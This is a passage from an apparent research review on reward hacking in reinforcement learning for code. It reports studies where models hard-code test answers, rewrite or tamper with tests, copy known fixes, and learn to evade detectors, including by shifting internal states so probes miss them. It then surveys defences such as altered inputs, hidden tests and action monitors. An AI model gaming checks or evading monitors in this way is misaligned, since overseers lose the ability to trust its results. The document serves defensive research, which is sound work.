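A penalty that only hides cheating could have effects beyond programming. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), cited by Wong and colleagues, found that models that learn to cheat in training can become misaligned more generally. *Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to argue that more varied training makes a language model more likely to reason about what earns reward, instead of learning separate habits that happen to earn it. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* argues that the way current models game tests increasingly resembles a general, though still somewhat incoherent, motivation to score well. If these last two arguments, which are not measurements,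 are right, a model that has learned to cheat undetected is worse than one that cheats openly.

### Learning from the detector's mistakes

Once a detector's output enters the reward, training favours whatever the detector scores low, including the cheats it misses. Jiang and colleagues used the reward

$$R = V - \lambda\psi,$$

where $V$ is 1 if the program passes the visible tests and 0 otherwise, $\psi$ is the detector's score between 0 and 1, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose $\lambda$ is 10 and a GRPO group contains three cheats and one honest program that fails the tests. The detector gives two of the cheats 0.9 and the third only 0.05.

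| Program | Detector score | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two caught cheats | 0.9 | −8 | −1.00 |
| Honest failure | 0 | 0 | +0.94 |
| Missed cheat | 0.05 | 0.5 | +1.06 |

At this stage the update mainly discourages the cheats that the detector catches. Once the policy stops producing them, a missed cheat in a group with three honest failures gets an advantage of +1.73, and each honest failure gets −0.58. Because the penalty has removed the obvious cheats, the policy now learns mostly from the ones the detector misses.

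How quickly this happens depends on how often the policy writes the missed form. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, each GRPO batch increases the log-weight of a behaviour by

$$\Delta\theta = \kappa\eta\,\pi\bar{A},$$

where $\pi$ is the share of samples that show the behaviour, $\bar{A}$ is their average advantage and $\kappa\eta$ is a constant of the training recipe. A disguised cheat that makes up 1% of the samples therefore spreads slowly at first.

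A policy can learn to evade a detector without any information that the detector exists. In a toy experiment, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) gave each action a hidden quality that determined its reward, plus a trait that had no effect on the reward but was correlated with the quality. Training made the trait more common. In the same way, if cheats written in a certain style happen to get low detector scores, training will make both the cheats and the style more common.

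### A penalty based on internal states

Jiang and colleagues gave programming-contest problems to Qwen3-8B, an open 8-billion-parameter model. The model had up to three attempts at each problem and was shown the first visible test it failed. The researchers recorded 173,561 sessions to build and test their detectors. In some sessions the model could edit both its solution and the tests, and in others the tests were read-only. GPT-5.4 labelled most sessions, and a simple rule labelled the rest as honest.

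The main reinforcement learning runs used read-only tests, so cheating meant hard-coding the visible answers or treating the visible inputs as special cases. The prompt allowed this by telling the model to pass the tests "by any means necessary" and naming recognition of the example inputs as an acceptable method. Jiang and colleagues found that removing this permission reduced the share of sessions with cheating from 22% to 0.9% before any reinforcement learning. Their experiment therefore tests whether a penalty can override an instruction that permits cheating, which is harder than discouraging a model from something it rarely does.

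Their detector uses a small classifier to turn the internal states that the model computes as it writes each token into a score. They measured accuracy by how often a detector scored a cheating session above an honest one on the same problem, where guessing would give 50%. The two versions they used as penalties reached 98% and 99%. Adding features of the finished files raised this to 99.7%, but they did not train a policy against that combined detector.

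The table shows results for 60 problems held out from training, averaged over the first 120 steps and 16 seeds for each penalty. The training data for these runs included some problems with a wrong visible test, which a correct program can't pass.

| Penalty strength $\lambda$ | Cheating, share of passing programs | Honest passes, share of all attempts |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 81.6% | 8.2% |
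| 0.5 | 81.3% | 9.5% |
| 1 | 29.8% | 23.1% |
| 10 | 2.7% | 27.4% |

In all settings with a strength of 2 or 10, cheating fell from 82–91% of passing programs to 1–5%, and honest passes rose from 5–8% of attempts to 27–32%.

The weakest penalty failed because even a detected cheat got a higher reward than a failed program. The detector gave successful cheats an average score of 0.88, so a penalty strength of 0.5 left them with a reward of 0.56, compared with about −0.08 for a failed program. With further training at this strength, cheating rose to 95% of passing programs. At a strength of 1, it eventually fell to zero, perhaps because an honest pass received about 0.99 and a detected cheat only 0.11.

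With a penalty, about 16–17% of attempts were judged honest and passed the hidden tests, compared with 3–6% without one. Roughly two in five of the programs that the judge called honest failed a hidden test. Ordinary bugs could explain these failures, but some may have been cheats that the judge also missed.

### A penalty based on words

Jiang and colleagues also trained policies against a much simpler detector, which uses only the words and pairs of words that appear in the files and how unusual they are. On recorded sessions with read-only tests, this detector ranked cheats above honest programs 96.7% of the time. Another simple detector, based on 22 countable features of the code and tests, did so 97.3% of the time, so before training there was little reason to prefer one to the other.

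During the first 120 steps, the penalty from the word classifier seemed to work. On held-out problems, 4.7% of passing programs were cheats, compared with 1.5% with the better internal-state detector. But over the next 120 steps, 46% of passing programs in training were cheats, compared with 1.5% with an internal-state detector. By then the classifier ranked cheats above honest programs only 14% of the time, far worse than guessing, and it gave 339 of the 344 cheats a score below 0.5.

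The classifier's main clue had probably been the comments. In the recorded sessions with read-only tests, 93% of cheating solutions named the shortcut in a comment, while most of the cheats that survived training had no comments. Other detectors, which had played no part in the training, still recognised most of these programs:

| Detector | Share of the 344 cheats flagged |
|---|---|
| Word classifier used as the penalty | 1% |
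| 22 features of the code and tests | 78% |
| 7 features of the code alone | 89% |
| Internal states | 96% |

This is the clearest published case of displacement in this setting. The programs still contained the visible answers, but the policy had learned to write them in a form that one particular detector missed.

The remaining cheats were concentrated in a few seeds, and the 95% interval for the cheating rate on held-out problems was 0.5% to 47.6%. A designer who trained only one policy against the word classifier might have seen no problem.

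Using the 22 features as the penalty gave a much better result. Between steps 140 and 240, cheating was 1.2% of passing programs and honest passes were 33.3% of attempts. With the better internal-state detector, these figures were 0.5% and 24.5%. A low-compute check on the program text can therefore stay effective during training, at least through step 240, if it measures the right things.

The seven features of the code include how many of the visible answers appear in it, whether the program reads its input, and how many fixed values it prints. A program that hard-codes the visible answers still works if its comments are removed, but it can't easily work without the answers.

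Jiang and colleagues report that a penalty based on these seven features alone "leaks", with cheating at 10.5% over the first 120 steps, against 2.5% with all 22 features. The other 15 features probably don't explain the difference, because they describe changes to the tests, which were read-only in these runs. The detectors could use only the same seven features to tell programs apart, though they weighted them differently. The uncertainty ranges for the two results also overlap.

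### When honest code gets penalised

A policy can also avoid a penalty by giving up. Jiang and colleagues tested a detector that appends the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and the answer "Yes" to the model's files, then reads the model's internal states at that point. With a penalty strength of 10, one version of this detector kept cheating close to zero, but the policy gradually stopped submitting programs:

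| Step | Empty submissions | Honest passes | Honest passes with the internal-state detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 41% | 18.5% | 24.3% |
| 240 | 74% | 7.2% | 26.7% |
| 360 | 90% | 2.2% | 21.8% |

The detector gave programs that passed the tests without shortcuts a score of about 0.2, which reduced their reward by 2 points at this penalty strength. Passing the tests added only 1 point, so a correct program's total reward was negative. With the internal-state detector, such programs lost just 0.05 points on average. The policy trained with this detector still submitted an empty file in about a fifth of its attempts at step 360, mostly because of a few bad seeds.

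The collapsed policies would have looked successful to anyone who checked only the cheating rate. A version of the same detector trained on more complete labels kept honest passes at 26.2% late in training, so the fault wasn't inherent in asking the model about its honesty.

The first set of labels left out many failed attempts to cheat. These are easy to overlook because a cheat that fails the tests earns no reward, but they matter in a detector's training data. Jiang and colleagues trained some detectors to recognise only successful cheats and tested them on sessions with editable tests. These detectors ranked cheating attempts above honest sessions between 13% and 65% of the time, while detectors trained to recognise all attempts did so 95–100% of the time. Nearly all the successful cheats in the training data came from sessions with read-only tests, but two detectors trained only on sessions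 with editable tests also did poorly, at 18% and 44%.

### Real detectors and random errors

Wong and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, without giving it permission to cheat. They used medium and hard problems from the LeetCode website and ran ten seeds for each condition. A program earned 3 points for passing every test and 0.5 for compiling. Because of a flaw in the setup, a program could replace the function that ran the tests. Without a detector, the model learned to do this in all ten runs.

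The experiments used two realistic detectors. One was a probe, a small classifier that reads the policy's internal states, trained on general examples of deception. The other was a judge, the language model Qwen3 235B, whose instructions described reward hacking without naming this flaw. A flagged program lost 3 points, but in most runs the policy still learned to cheat. Policies trained against the judge ended up only slightly better at programming than the original model, and those trained against the probe ended up slightly worse.

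Wong and colleagues then simulated detectors by randomly flipping some of the true labels. Simulated detectors that were right 90% or 70% of the time did at least as well as real ones of equal or higher accuracy. A policy can't learn to exploit random errors, because no feature of a program predicts them.

They also compared the expected rewards. With the 90% detector, a successful cheat earns 3.5 points and loses 3 points nine times in ten:

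$$3.5 - 0.9 \times 3 = 0.8.$$

An honest attempt earns 0.5 for compiling, succeeds about 35% of the time at the stage when cheating usually takes off, and suffers a false alarm one time in ten:

$$0.5 + 0.35 \times 3 - 0.1 \times 3 = 1.25.$$

Trying therefore yields more reward. With the error rates that Wong and colleagues measured before training, the same calculation gives more complicated results for the other detectors.

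| Detector | Cheats caught | False alarms | Reward for cheating | Reward for trying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 90% accurate | 90% | 10% | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| Simulated, 70% accurate | 70% | 30% | 1.40 | 0.65 |
| Judge, 86% accurate | 67% | 3.5% | 1.48 | 1.45 |
| Probe, 76% accurate | 51% | 9.6% | 1.97 | 1.26 |

The judge was 86% accurate largely because it rarely flagged honest programs. It missed a third of the cheating programs, so cheating earned as much reward as an honest attempt even before the policy had learned to evade detection. The probe missed half of the cheating programs, which left a clear incentive to cheat. Part of the gap between the real detectors and the 90% simulation is therefore not due to patterns in the real detectors' errors.

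The simulated 70% detector gave the policy a much stronger incentive to cheat than the judge did, yet it suppressed cheating at least as well. This supports Wong and colleagues' conclusion that predictable errors do more harm than random ones. Average rewards don't explain why the 70% detector suppressed any cheating, since cheating earned more than twice as much reward as trying.

### How the policies evaded the detectors

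Policies trained against the probe first relied on cheats that it already missed. After cheating had become common, their internal states also changed so that the probe gave lower scores to the same text. Wong and colleagues detected this by running the original model on the trained policies' programs and comparing the probe's scores for the two models. The change was mostly in the layers near the one the probe read. The policies' only information about the probe was its effect on the reward.

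An explanation followed the code in 5% of cheats in the runs without a detector and 29% in the runs with the judge. The judge missed cheats with these explanations slightly more often, but the correlation was only about 0.03. No single pattern of this kind explains much of the judge's failure.

In three of these runs, the judge's accuracy fell by 43%. Wong and colleagues then gave the programs to three other judges that had not been used in training, and their accuracy fell by 30–34%. Evasion therefore carried over to other judges, whereas most of Jiang and colleagues' other detectors still caught the cheats that escaped their word classifier. The results probably differ because the detectors use different evidence. Language-model judges all read the same text and may be misled by the same explanations, which do not affect a count of hard-coded answers.

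Stronger judges remained more effective during training. GLM 5.1, a larger model than Qwen3 235B, caught the same share of cheats before training (67%), but the policy trained against it solved 19.4% of problems, compared with 12.7% for the policy trained against Qwen3 235B. Letting the judges reason before answering helped Qwen3 235B but made GLM 5.1 less accurate by the end of training. Tests on a fixed set of programs couldn't have predicted either result.

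Using training data from the same environment made a larger difference. Wong and colleagues trained a new probe on programs from three earlier runs in which the policy had learned to cheat. The probe suppressed cheating in repeats of those runs and on seven new seeds, although in the new runs the policy's internal states still shifted away from those the probe could detect. These runs used an easier set of problems, which also helps suppress cheating.

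The same three researchers had found something similar a year earlier in *Steering RL Training*, a benchmark with three runs of 200 steps for each method. A probe trained on the environment's own data was only 80% accurate during training, but the policies trained against it never learned to cheat. With a simulated detector that was 90% accurate, one run in three cheated. The later study's standard probe was not trained on examples from the environment, which may explain why its result looks like the opposite. The benchmark's judge was only about 50% accurate, but it caught 85–95% of the cheats and gave some protection, though it considerably reduced programming ability. These results also suggest that the share of cheats a detector catches matters more than its overall accuracy.

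Training data may explain much of the difference between the two main studies, since Jiang and colleagues' successful detectors had also been trained on thousands of cheats by the same model on similar problems. Jiang and colleagues' policies also had far fewer chances to find a way round the detectors. They wrote eight programs per step, or at most 2,880 in 360 steps, not counting retries, while Wong and colleagues' policies wrote 102,400. Nobody has shown that Jiang and colleagues' detectors would remain effective in training on that scale.

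### Stronger penalties and screening

Wong and colleagues varied the penalty from half to twice the reward for a correct program. They also compared a fixed penalty for every flagged program with one proportional to the detector's score. Weak or infrequent penalties failed because the policy could incur them and keep cheating. The more the penalty contributed to the reward early in training, the fewer runs ended in cheating (a correlation of −0.65).

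Heavier penalties also moved the policy's internal states further from what the probe could detect, though this correlation was weaker (−0.24). With the largest proportional penalty, 40% of runs collapsed into writing programs that made no attempt at the problem. A proportional penalty lowers the reward for nearly every program, and in these runs the average penalty was close to the reward for a correct answer. Such collapses were rare across the study, occurring in 12 of 670 runs.

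Jiang and colleagues used a proportional penalty that was far larger relative to the reward for passing, but it rarely caused a collapse with the internal-state detector, probably because this detector gave honest programs scores close to zero. A designer can therefore judge whether a large penalty is safe by checking how much reward the average honest program loses.

Screening, a gentler alternative, leaves flagged programs out of the update. Screening with the probe prevented the change in the policy's internal states, but some runs still learned to cheat in ways the probe had always missed. Screening with the judge brought no benefit.

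Screening can fail even with perfect labels. Wong and colleagues removed every successful cheat from the updates, but the policy still learned to cheat in four of ten runs. They counted a program as a cheat only if it replaced the tests and failed the real ones. Programs that replaced the tests and also solved the problem stayed in and earned full reward, so training reinforced replacing the tests and never discouraged doing so to cheat. Jiang and colleagues found the same labelling problem with failed attempts.

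Wong and colleagues also applied their findings to two tasks that don't involve code. In one, the model could earn partial credit by agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis, and in the other it could pad a biography with false details. They flagged more responses, replaced hard problems with easier ones and used a stronger judge. These changes reduced agreement with wrong diagnoses by 23 percentage points and eliminated the padding, which their first judge-based penalty had not affected. An improved probe reduced the padding by only 9 points. It had caught 68% of the false details in its test data, but only about 30% of those that emerged in training.

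### Making honest work pay

Wong and colleagues also reduced cheating by training on easier problems, without changing the detector. The model initially solved 20% of their standard problems and 49% of an easier set of the same size. Without any detector, all runs on the standard set cheated, compared with 60% on the easier set. On the easier set, cheating also began 70 steps later on average, and the trained policies solved 4 percentage points more of the test problems. Doubling the length of these runs made little difference, so the easier problems hadn't merely delayed the cheating.

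The expected rewards may explain this. With the 90% detector, when the model solves 20% of problems, an honest attempt earns 0.8 on average, the same as cheating. When the model solves 49%, an honest attempt earns 1.67 on average.

Wu and Tang (2026), in *When Reward Hacking Rebounds*, studied what happens when models can rarely earn reward honestly. They adapted the setting from *Steering RL Training* for two models of about 3 and 4 billion parameters. In the first ten steps, many programs replaced the tests with new ones that the models' own solutions failed. The models then went back to trying to solve the problems honestly, with little success. After about step 25, they began replacing the tests again, this time with ones that always passed.

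These runs had no penalty, so "rebound" here doesn't mean that a penalised shortcut came back. The first form of cheating disappeared because it didn't work. Cheating returned sooner when Wu and Tang limited how many correct programs could count towards each update. On easier problems, the larger model never returned to cheating, but the smaller one, which solved fewer problems, did.

They then added a penalty based on a pattern in the model's internal states. They had derived this pattern from pairs of sentences about taking shortcuts outside programming.

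| Model | Cheating without penalty | With penalty | Problems solved without penalty | With penalty | Trained without the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 99.9% | 24.9% | 1.2% | 12.0% | 15.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.9% | 15.1% | 1.9% | 5.1% | 6.8% |

The penalty multiplies the reward of any program whose score is above its group's average. When Phi-4-mini was trained with a penalty strength of 1, 84% of programs still cheated, compared with only 24.9% at a strength of 2. The rate fell so sharply because a successful cheat whose score is one standard deviation above average gets a reward of 0.94 at strength 1, more than the 0.5 for an honest failure, but −1.62 at strength 2. However, at strength 2, an honest program with an above-average score also gets a negative reward, because the penalty depends only on how its score compares with its group's average.

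Wu and Tang don't report how the remaining cheats scored, so the policy may have learned to evade the detector or may have kept some cheats that the detector caught. They checked that training leaves the pattern in the internal states intact, but only in models trained without the penalty. They also describe reading the internal states at the end of the prompt, which is the same for every program in a group and would give them all the same score. Presumably they read the states at the end of the program instead.

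### What this means for a keyword rule

The lazy-sort rule on SDS resembles the word classifier more than the features that survived training. A lazy sort can leave out the word "sorted" and can mention the interactions without using them, whereas a hard-coded program must contain the answers. Policies trained against the word classifier took more than 100 steps to become mostly undetectable. On SDS, the original model probably already writes lazy sorts that escape the rule, so the policy would have to learn little to evade it.

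However, the incentive to keep an undetected lazy sort is much weaker. In these cheating experiments, a cheat that escaped the detector earned as much as a correct program. On SDS, a lazy sort that escapes the keyword rule only avoids a deduction of 0.04, which matters little once a working search appears in the group. Evasion is therefore likely to be common but short-lived, unless the policy never finds a working search. This kind of rule would be a poor choice for a specification shortcut, because an undetected one keeps its full reward.

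A low count of flagged programs at the end of a short run is weak evidence. Massoudi and colleagues trained for 90 steps, and the penalty from the word classifier still looked effective after 120, though the comparison is rough because each SDS step used 256 programs instead of eight.

A designer using a keyword rule can guard against displacement by keeping a second detector out of the reward. The second detector should rely on different evidence, since Wong and colleagues' spare judges shared the weaknesses of the one in use. For SDS, it could be a data-flow check. If the keyword rule flags fewer programs over time but the data-flow check does not, the policy is disguising its lazy sorts. The same comparison would work for bans on library calls in GPU kernels. Once the second detector becomes part of the reward, the policy starts learning to exploit that detector's mistakes too, and the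 designer needs another detector to measure the result.

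## Testing programs on altered and hidden cases

A second detector can run the program on cases where a shortcut and a real solution should give different outputs. It doesn't need to read the program's text or the model's internal states. A sorting program that uses a shortcut can't pass this kind of test by calling another function or adding a comment, because the test checks only the output.

### Changing one interaction

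In the four-item instance, a program must choose two items from A, B, C and D, which have weights of 5, 4, 1 and 1. The interactions are −10 for A–B and +12 for C–D. Suppose the harness changes the A–B interaction to +10 and reruns each program. The table gives hand-calculated selections and scores as an illustration.

| Program | A–B at −10 | A–B at +10 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain lazy sort | A, B (−1) | A, B (19) |
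| Lazy sort with interactions times a disguised zero | A, B (−1) | A, B (19) |
| Program that prints "C, D" | C, D (14) | C, D (14) |
| Greedy rule | A, C (6) | A, B (19) |
| Full search | C, D (14) | A, B (19) |

The first three programs make the same choices after the change. A program whose choices never change with the interactions isn't using them, whatever its code contains. The test catches the disguised zero, which the text rule and the syntax-tree and data-flow checks would miss.

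The comparison between the two runs is essential. On the altered instance alone, the lazy sort gets 19, the best possible score.

The size of the change matters too. The greedy rule switches to A and B once their interaction rises above −3, but a full search switches only above 5, when A and B together beat the 14 from C and D. If the harness raised the interaction only to 0, the greedy rule would change its selection and the best program in the table would not. If the harness instead lowered the C–D interaction to −12, the search would switch to A and C. The greedy rule already selects A and C, and it would keep them because it never considers C and D together. A harness should therefore try several changes and flag a program only if none of them alters its selection. It can use an exact solver to confirm that at least one change alters the best selection.

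Programs that use randomness can give different answers to the same input. One that picks two of four items at random will change its selection on the second run five times in six. If the harness uses the same random seed (the number that determines a program's random choices) for the original and altered inputs, a changed selection normally means that the program used the changed input, although a search that runs until a time limit can still vary. Otherwise, the harness can run the original instance twice to measure this random variation. Similarly, Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, runs each test input twice on a reference program and discards any input that gives two different results. The harness should also use a new seed for each test. Rajan found a program in a public training set that detected the tests' random seeds and returned answers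 from a stored table.

The extra runs take little time on SDS. Massoudi and colleagues' trained solvers take about 0.19 seconds, so rerunning all 23,040 programs from a training run at that speed would take a little over an hour of processor time. On software projects whose tests take minutes, the extra runs could take too long to be practical.

A program can also respond to the interactions but use them badly. For example, a program might rank each item by its weight plus the total of all its interactions. On the original instance, the totals are −5, −6, 13 and 13, so it picks C and D. When the A–B interaction becomes +10, it switches to A and B. Both choices get the best score. But if the only interactions are +10 between A and C and +10 between B and D, the totals are 15, 14, 11 and 11. The program then picks A and B and scores 9, although A and C would score 16. It has counted bonuses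 that depend on items it didn't select, and this mistake can be detected only from its score.

A policy could learn to exploit a bonus for responding to alterations, for instance by swapping one item whenever an interaction changes sign. It would be safer to add the altered instances to the training set and score them normally. The full search then has the highest average over the two versions above, at 16.5, compared with 14 for the printed answer, 12.5 for the greedy rule and 9 for the lazy sort. Further alterations would lower the printed answer's average. The designer can then keep the test for a response out of the reward and use it to monitor the policy.

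### Metamorphic testing

Software engineers have long used metamorphic testing to check programs whose correct output they don't know. They run the program on related inputs and compare the results. For example, the sine of $x$ must equal the sine of $\pi - x$, so if a program gives different values for the two, at least one is wrong. *Metamorphic Testing* (2020), the online version of the report that proposed the method, recommends building new test cases from ones that a program has apparently passed, to look for errors those cases missed.

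The method suits programs that search for good solutions, because the best solution is often unknown. In *Testing of Heuristic Methods*, Barus, Chen and colleagues applied it to a greedy algorithm for the set covering problem, the task of finding the collection of sets with the lowest total weight that together contain every required element. They found it effective at detecting faults.

*Metamorphic Testing*, a review of the field by Chen, Kuo and colleagues, defines a metamorphic relation as a necessary property of the intended function across several inputs and outputs. By that standard, "the selection must change" is a valid relation for SDS only when the designer knows that the best selection has changed, because a perfect solver keeps its selection whenever the best one stays the same.

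Reordering the items gives a valid relation without that knowledge, because it can't change the best score. If the harness lists the four items as D, C, B, A, a program hard-coded to print the third and fourth items selects B and A instead of C and D, and scores −1. Reordering doesn't catch the lazy sort, which selects A and B in either order. The harness should compare scores rather than selections, because the greedy rule may now harmlessly break its tie in favour of D instead of C.

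### Renaming the objects in a logic puzzle

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) used this idea to detect shortcuts in logic puzzles. Each puzzle describes some trains and their cars and states which trains go east. The model must write a logical rule that explains the directions, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". Some models instead listed the eastbound trains by name. A verifier accepts this list if it checks only whether the rule gives every train the right direction.

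Their method, Isomorphic Perturbation Testing, checks the same answer again after renaming every train and car, leaving properties such as colour unchanged. A rule about red cars still works, while a list of the old names fails. Helff and colleagues count an answer as a shortcut if it passes the first check and fails the second. They gave each model 1,000 puzzles in four levels of difficulty. Here are the results for some of the models, all released in 2025 or earlier:

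| Model | Shortcuts, all 1,000 puzzles | Shortcuts, 250 hardest | Genuinely solved, 250 hardest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4 | 1 | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 83 | 59 | 44% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 32 | 18 | 23% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 0 | 0 | 8% |
| GPT-5 nano | 368 | 184 | 3% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 13 | 7 | 2% |
| OLMo-3 32B | 0 | 0 | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 1% |

Helff and colleagues conclude that these shortcuts are specific to models trained by reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards. None of the models they class as trained without it took a shortcut, even when they failed nearly every hard puzzle. But two OLMo-3 models with this training took none either. Helff and colleagues also assume how OpenAI's models were trained, and one of these, GPT-5 nano, produced about three-quarters of the shortcuts. Comparing OLMo-3 32B with OLMo-3.1 is more informative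 because the newer model had the same kind of training for longer, but the effect is small, since OLMo-3.1 took 13 shortcuts in 1,000 puzzles.

Their training experiment is stronger evidence. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model for about 500 steps, one rewarded by the original verifier and the other by the verifier that renames the objects. When the model was trained with the original verifier, the rewards from the two verifiers diverged around step 250, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10. When it was trained with the renaming verifier, the gap stayed near zero. Each version had only one run, but the two runs differed only in the verifier.

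The stricter verifier corrects the outcome reward, so it doesn't need a description of what shortcuts look like. Some models disguised their lists of trains as rules, for example by writing that a train goes east if it contains any of several named cars. A text check for the form of a rule would accept this, but the rule fails when the cars are renamed. But renaming wouldn't catch a list that identified each train by its full set of colours and lengths. To catch that, the verifier would need to test it on new trains that follow the same rule.

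### Hidden cases from the same source

The simplest way to get new cases is to hold back some of the existing tests. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave three coding agents 154 hard programming-contest problems in a folder where the agents could read and edit the tests. They held back 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten per problem, and found that this added little beyond a language-model judge.

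Fourteen programs passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one:

| Type of program | Number |
|---|---|
| Reward hacking, such as hard-coded answers | 7 |
| Heuristic that doesn't solve the general problem | 3 |
| Honest program that was too slow | 3 |
| Honest program that missed an unusual case | 1 |

More than a quarter of the alarms were therefore false. The hidden tests also missed some shortcuts. On the 145 problems with fair tests, no hard-coded program passed every hidden test, but three heuristic programs did. One heuristic in the study tried every arrangement for inputs up to size 3 and printed 0 for anything larger. If 0 is the right answer to most large inputs, a hidden test from the same collection will probably accept this heuristic too. A lazy sort would do just as well on hidden SDS instances if they all had negligible interactions.

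The judges read only the problem and the finished program. On the problems with fair tests, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed nothing, and two other models made no errors. However, the data contained only 12 confirmed cases, and people only spot-checked the programs that no detector had flagged, so some shortcuts may have been counted as honest. Contest programs are also short, and on the longer coding sessions that Deshpande and colleagues collected, a newer model scored only 63%.

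Hidden tests are useful against programs that depend on the particular visible cases. They are much less useful against a guess that fits the whole collection of cases that the tests come from. Drawing more tests from that collection helps only if the guess gives wrong answers on some of them.

### Cases aimed at what the visible tests leave out

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) contains 30 tasks in which agents build large programs, such as databases and compilers. The visible tests check each feature separately, while the hidden tests combine features, as the specification requires.

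One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. It had separate code for joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups, and these parts couldn't pass information to one another. This resembles a lazy sort in that the program ignores how the parts interact. In a more blatant case, an agent's "compiler" was a 2,900-line table of stored outputs for the visible tests. It passed 97% of those tests and none of the hidden ones. The same search had earlier produced a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but it selected the table because the table scored higher on the visible tests.

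Zhao and colleagues call any gap between the two scores reward hacking, although they acknowledge that the database program wasn't a deliberate exploit. *Countdown-Code* is more careful, noting that an honest mistake can also pass visible tests and fail hidden ones. The distinction matters to an evaluator judging intent, but a reward that includes the hidden tests should penalise both deliberate exploits and honest mistakes.

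Showing the agents tests that combined features had mixed results. The gap on the database task shrank from 35 to 9 percentage points, but the gap on the compiler task grew by 25 points, and on several tasks it barely changed. Zhao and colleagues suggest that such tests help an agent that can do the work but lacks the signal, and can backfire when the work is too hard for it. The agents were searching for programs with a fixed model, so training a model on such tests might have a different effect.

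A fixed hidden suite also checks only what its designer anticipated. In *TestJack*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore had a language model read each submitted program, look for requirements it might violate, and write new tests for them. They kept a test only if the reference solution passed it, and a second model checked that the task description required the tested behaviour. Of 4,487 runs that had passed their official tests, 34.4% failed at least one new test. In one task, a program had to compress its saved data. The official tests checked only that the result was smaller, so the program cut a piece off the compressed file, which made it unreadable.

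Writing tests for each program takes a lot of computing, so Yao and colleagues also tried writing them for a random sample of programs and reusing them on every other program for the same task. On three of their five benchmarks, this found 72.4% of the failures with 15.4% of the computing.

The check against the reference solution is essential, because Rajan found that 61.9% of tests written by a language model to block known exploits failed on the correct program. Rajan also measured a much lower rate of wrong programs than Yao and colleagues. Of 873 rewarded runs in an open coding agent's training data, 19.4% behaved differently from the reference on a case the task described, but a model reviewer judged only 6.9% to be wrong. The two studies used different tasks and definitions, so their rates aren't directly comparable. SDS avoids most of the difficulty of judging correctness because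 the harness can score any valid selection without a reference solution.

Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026), in *Multi-step SWE*, built several of these ideas into the graders for 69 long programming tasks. When a task asks for faster code, the grader generates its inputs at grading time and uses different ones to check correctness and speed. It also changes the input before every timed call. Before they added this, a program that stored earlier outputs appeared to speed up an encryption function 194-fold, compared with 38-fold for the reference. For public test suites that an agent might have memorised, they also use altered versions with different answers. They found some of the weaknesses by attacking their own graders, but they haven't trained a model against the graders, which would be a harder test.

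### Programs that change the test

New inputs can't help if the model controls the program that checks its outputs. In the arithmetic puzzles of *Countdown-Code*, the model must combine numbers to reach a target, and it can edit both the file with the numbers and target and the file with the test. The training reward depends on the test as the model leaves it. A run counts as cheating if it passes that test but gives a wrong answer to the original puzzle.

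A 7-billion-parameter model trained on demonstrations that included a few cheats cheated in 96% of final test runs, always by editing the test file. A 3-billion-parameter model trained without demonstrations cheated in about 61% of runs, always by changing the target to a number it could reach. A check that protected only the test file would have missed every cheat by the smaller model.

Cheating in this setting requires changing a file, so the harness can detect it by comparing files with the originals. Deducting 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 from the reward for a detected cheat brought cheating below 20% in the 7-billion-parameter model, and its rate of correct answers kept rising. The smallest deduction still left a cheat with a reward of 0.75. The model solved about 78% of puzzles when the cheating demonstrations were removed before training, so honest work can earn slightly more on average than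 a penalised cheat.

When the models moved to ordinary coding problems after the puzzle training, they hard-coded visible answers in up to 41% of the programs that passed the visible tests. Hard-coding leaves the tests unchanged, so comparing files was no longer enough, and the researchers used a language-model judge to look for it.

### Correct programs copied from elsewhere

In the cases so far, the shortcut produces a program that fails somewhere, but on software-repair tasks an agent can take a shortcut and still submit a correct program. The agent receives a bug report and a copy of a public project, and the project's actual fix is often online. If the agent submits that fix, the program should pass every fair test. Programmers look up existing fixes too, and doing so counts as a shortcut here only because the training is meant to teach the model to find the fault itself.

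*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes an audit of how agents obtained their repairs. Although the team had already removed later changes from the projects' histories and disabled network access for tasks that didn't need it, 4.3% of runs still retrieved material containing the solution. These runs passed 72.3% of the time, compared with 60.0% for all runs. Runs that tampered with the testing software passed 41.5% of the time, perhaps because agents resort to tampering on harder tasks.

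The team then added a monitor to the training. It records each agent's commands, network requests, use of the project's history, and the files it opened or edited. If the record matches a known pattern, such as opening the page with the original repair, the run loses reward. The team also has an AI reviewer inspect a sample of runs at intervals and add any new tricks to the list of patterns. This table shows the average results on three benchmarks:

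| Result | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed with no flagged action | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed with a flagged action | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| All passes | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The overall pass rate fell by almost 8 percentage points, as one would expect if some earlier passes depended on looking up the answer. The rise in unflagged passes is harder to interpret because the same monitor set the penalty and measured the result. If the policy found a way to retrieve repairs that the monitor didn't recognise, those runs would count as clean. Some flagged runs might also have succeeded without the material they opened, so the policy could have gained unflagged passes just by avoiding the flagged commands. Testing both policies with no network access and no stored copies of the repair would give a better comparison.

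Removing every copy of the answer is difficult. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes agents that downloaded existing fixes and, in earlier experiments, recovered solutions from cached files or preinstalled copies of the project. Its developers had to repeat their clean-up several times because each round of checks exposed more weaknesses. In *Multi-step SWE*, 56 of the 69 tasks block all network access except to the model itself, and the graders search the agent's files, including compressed ones, for copies of the original software.

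### Which shortcuts each test separates from honest work

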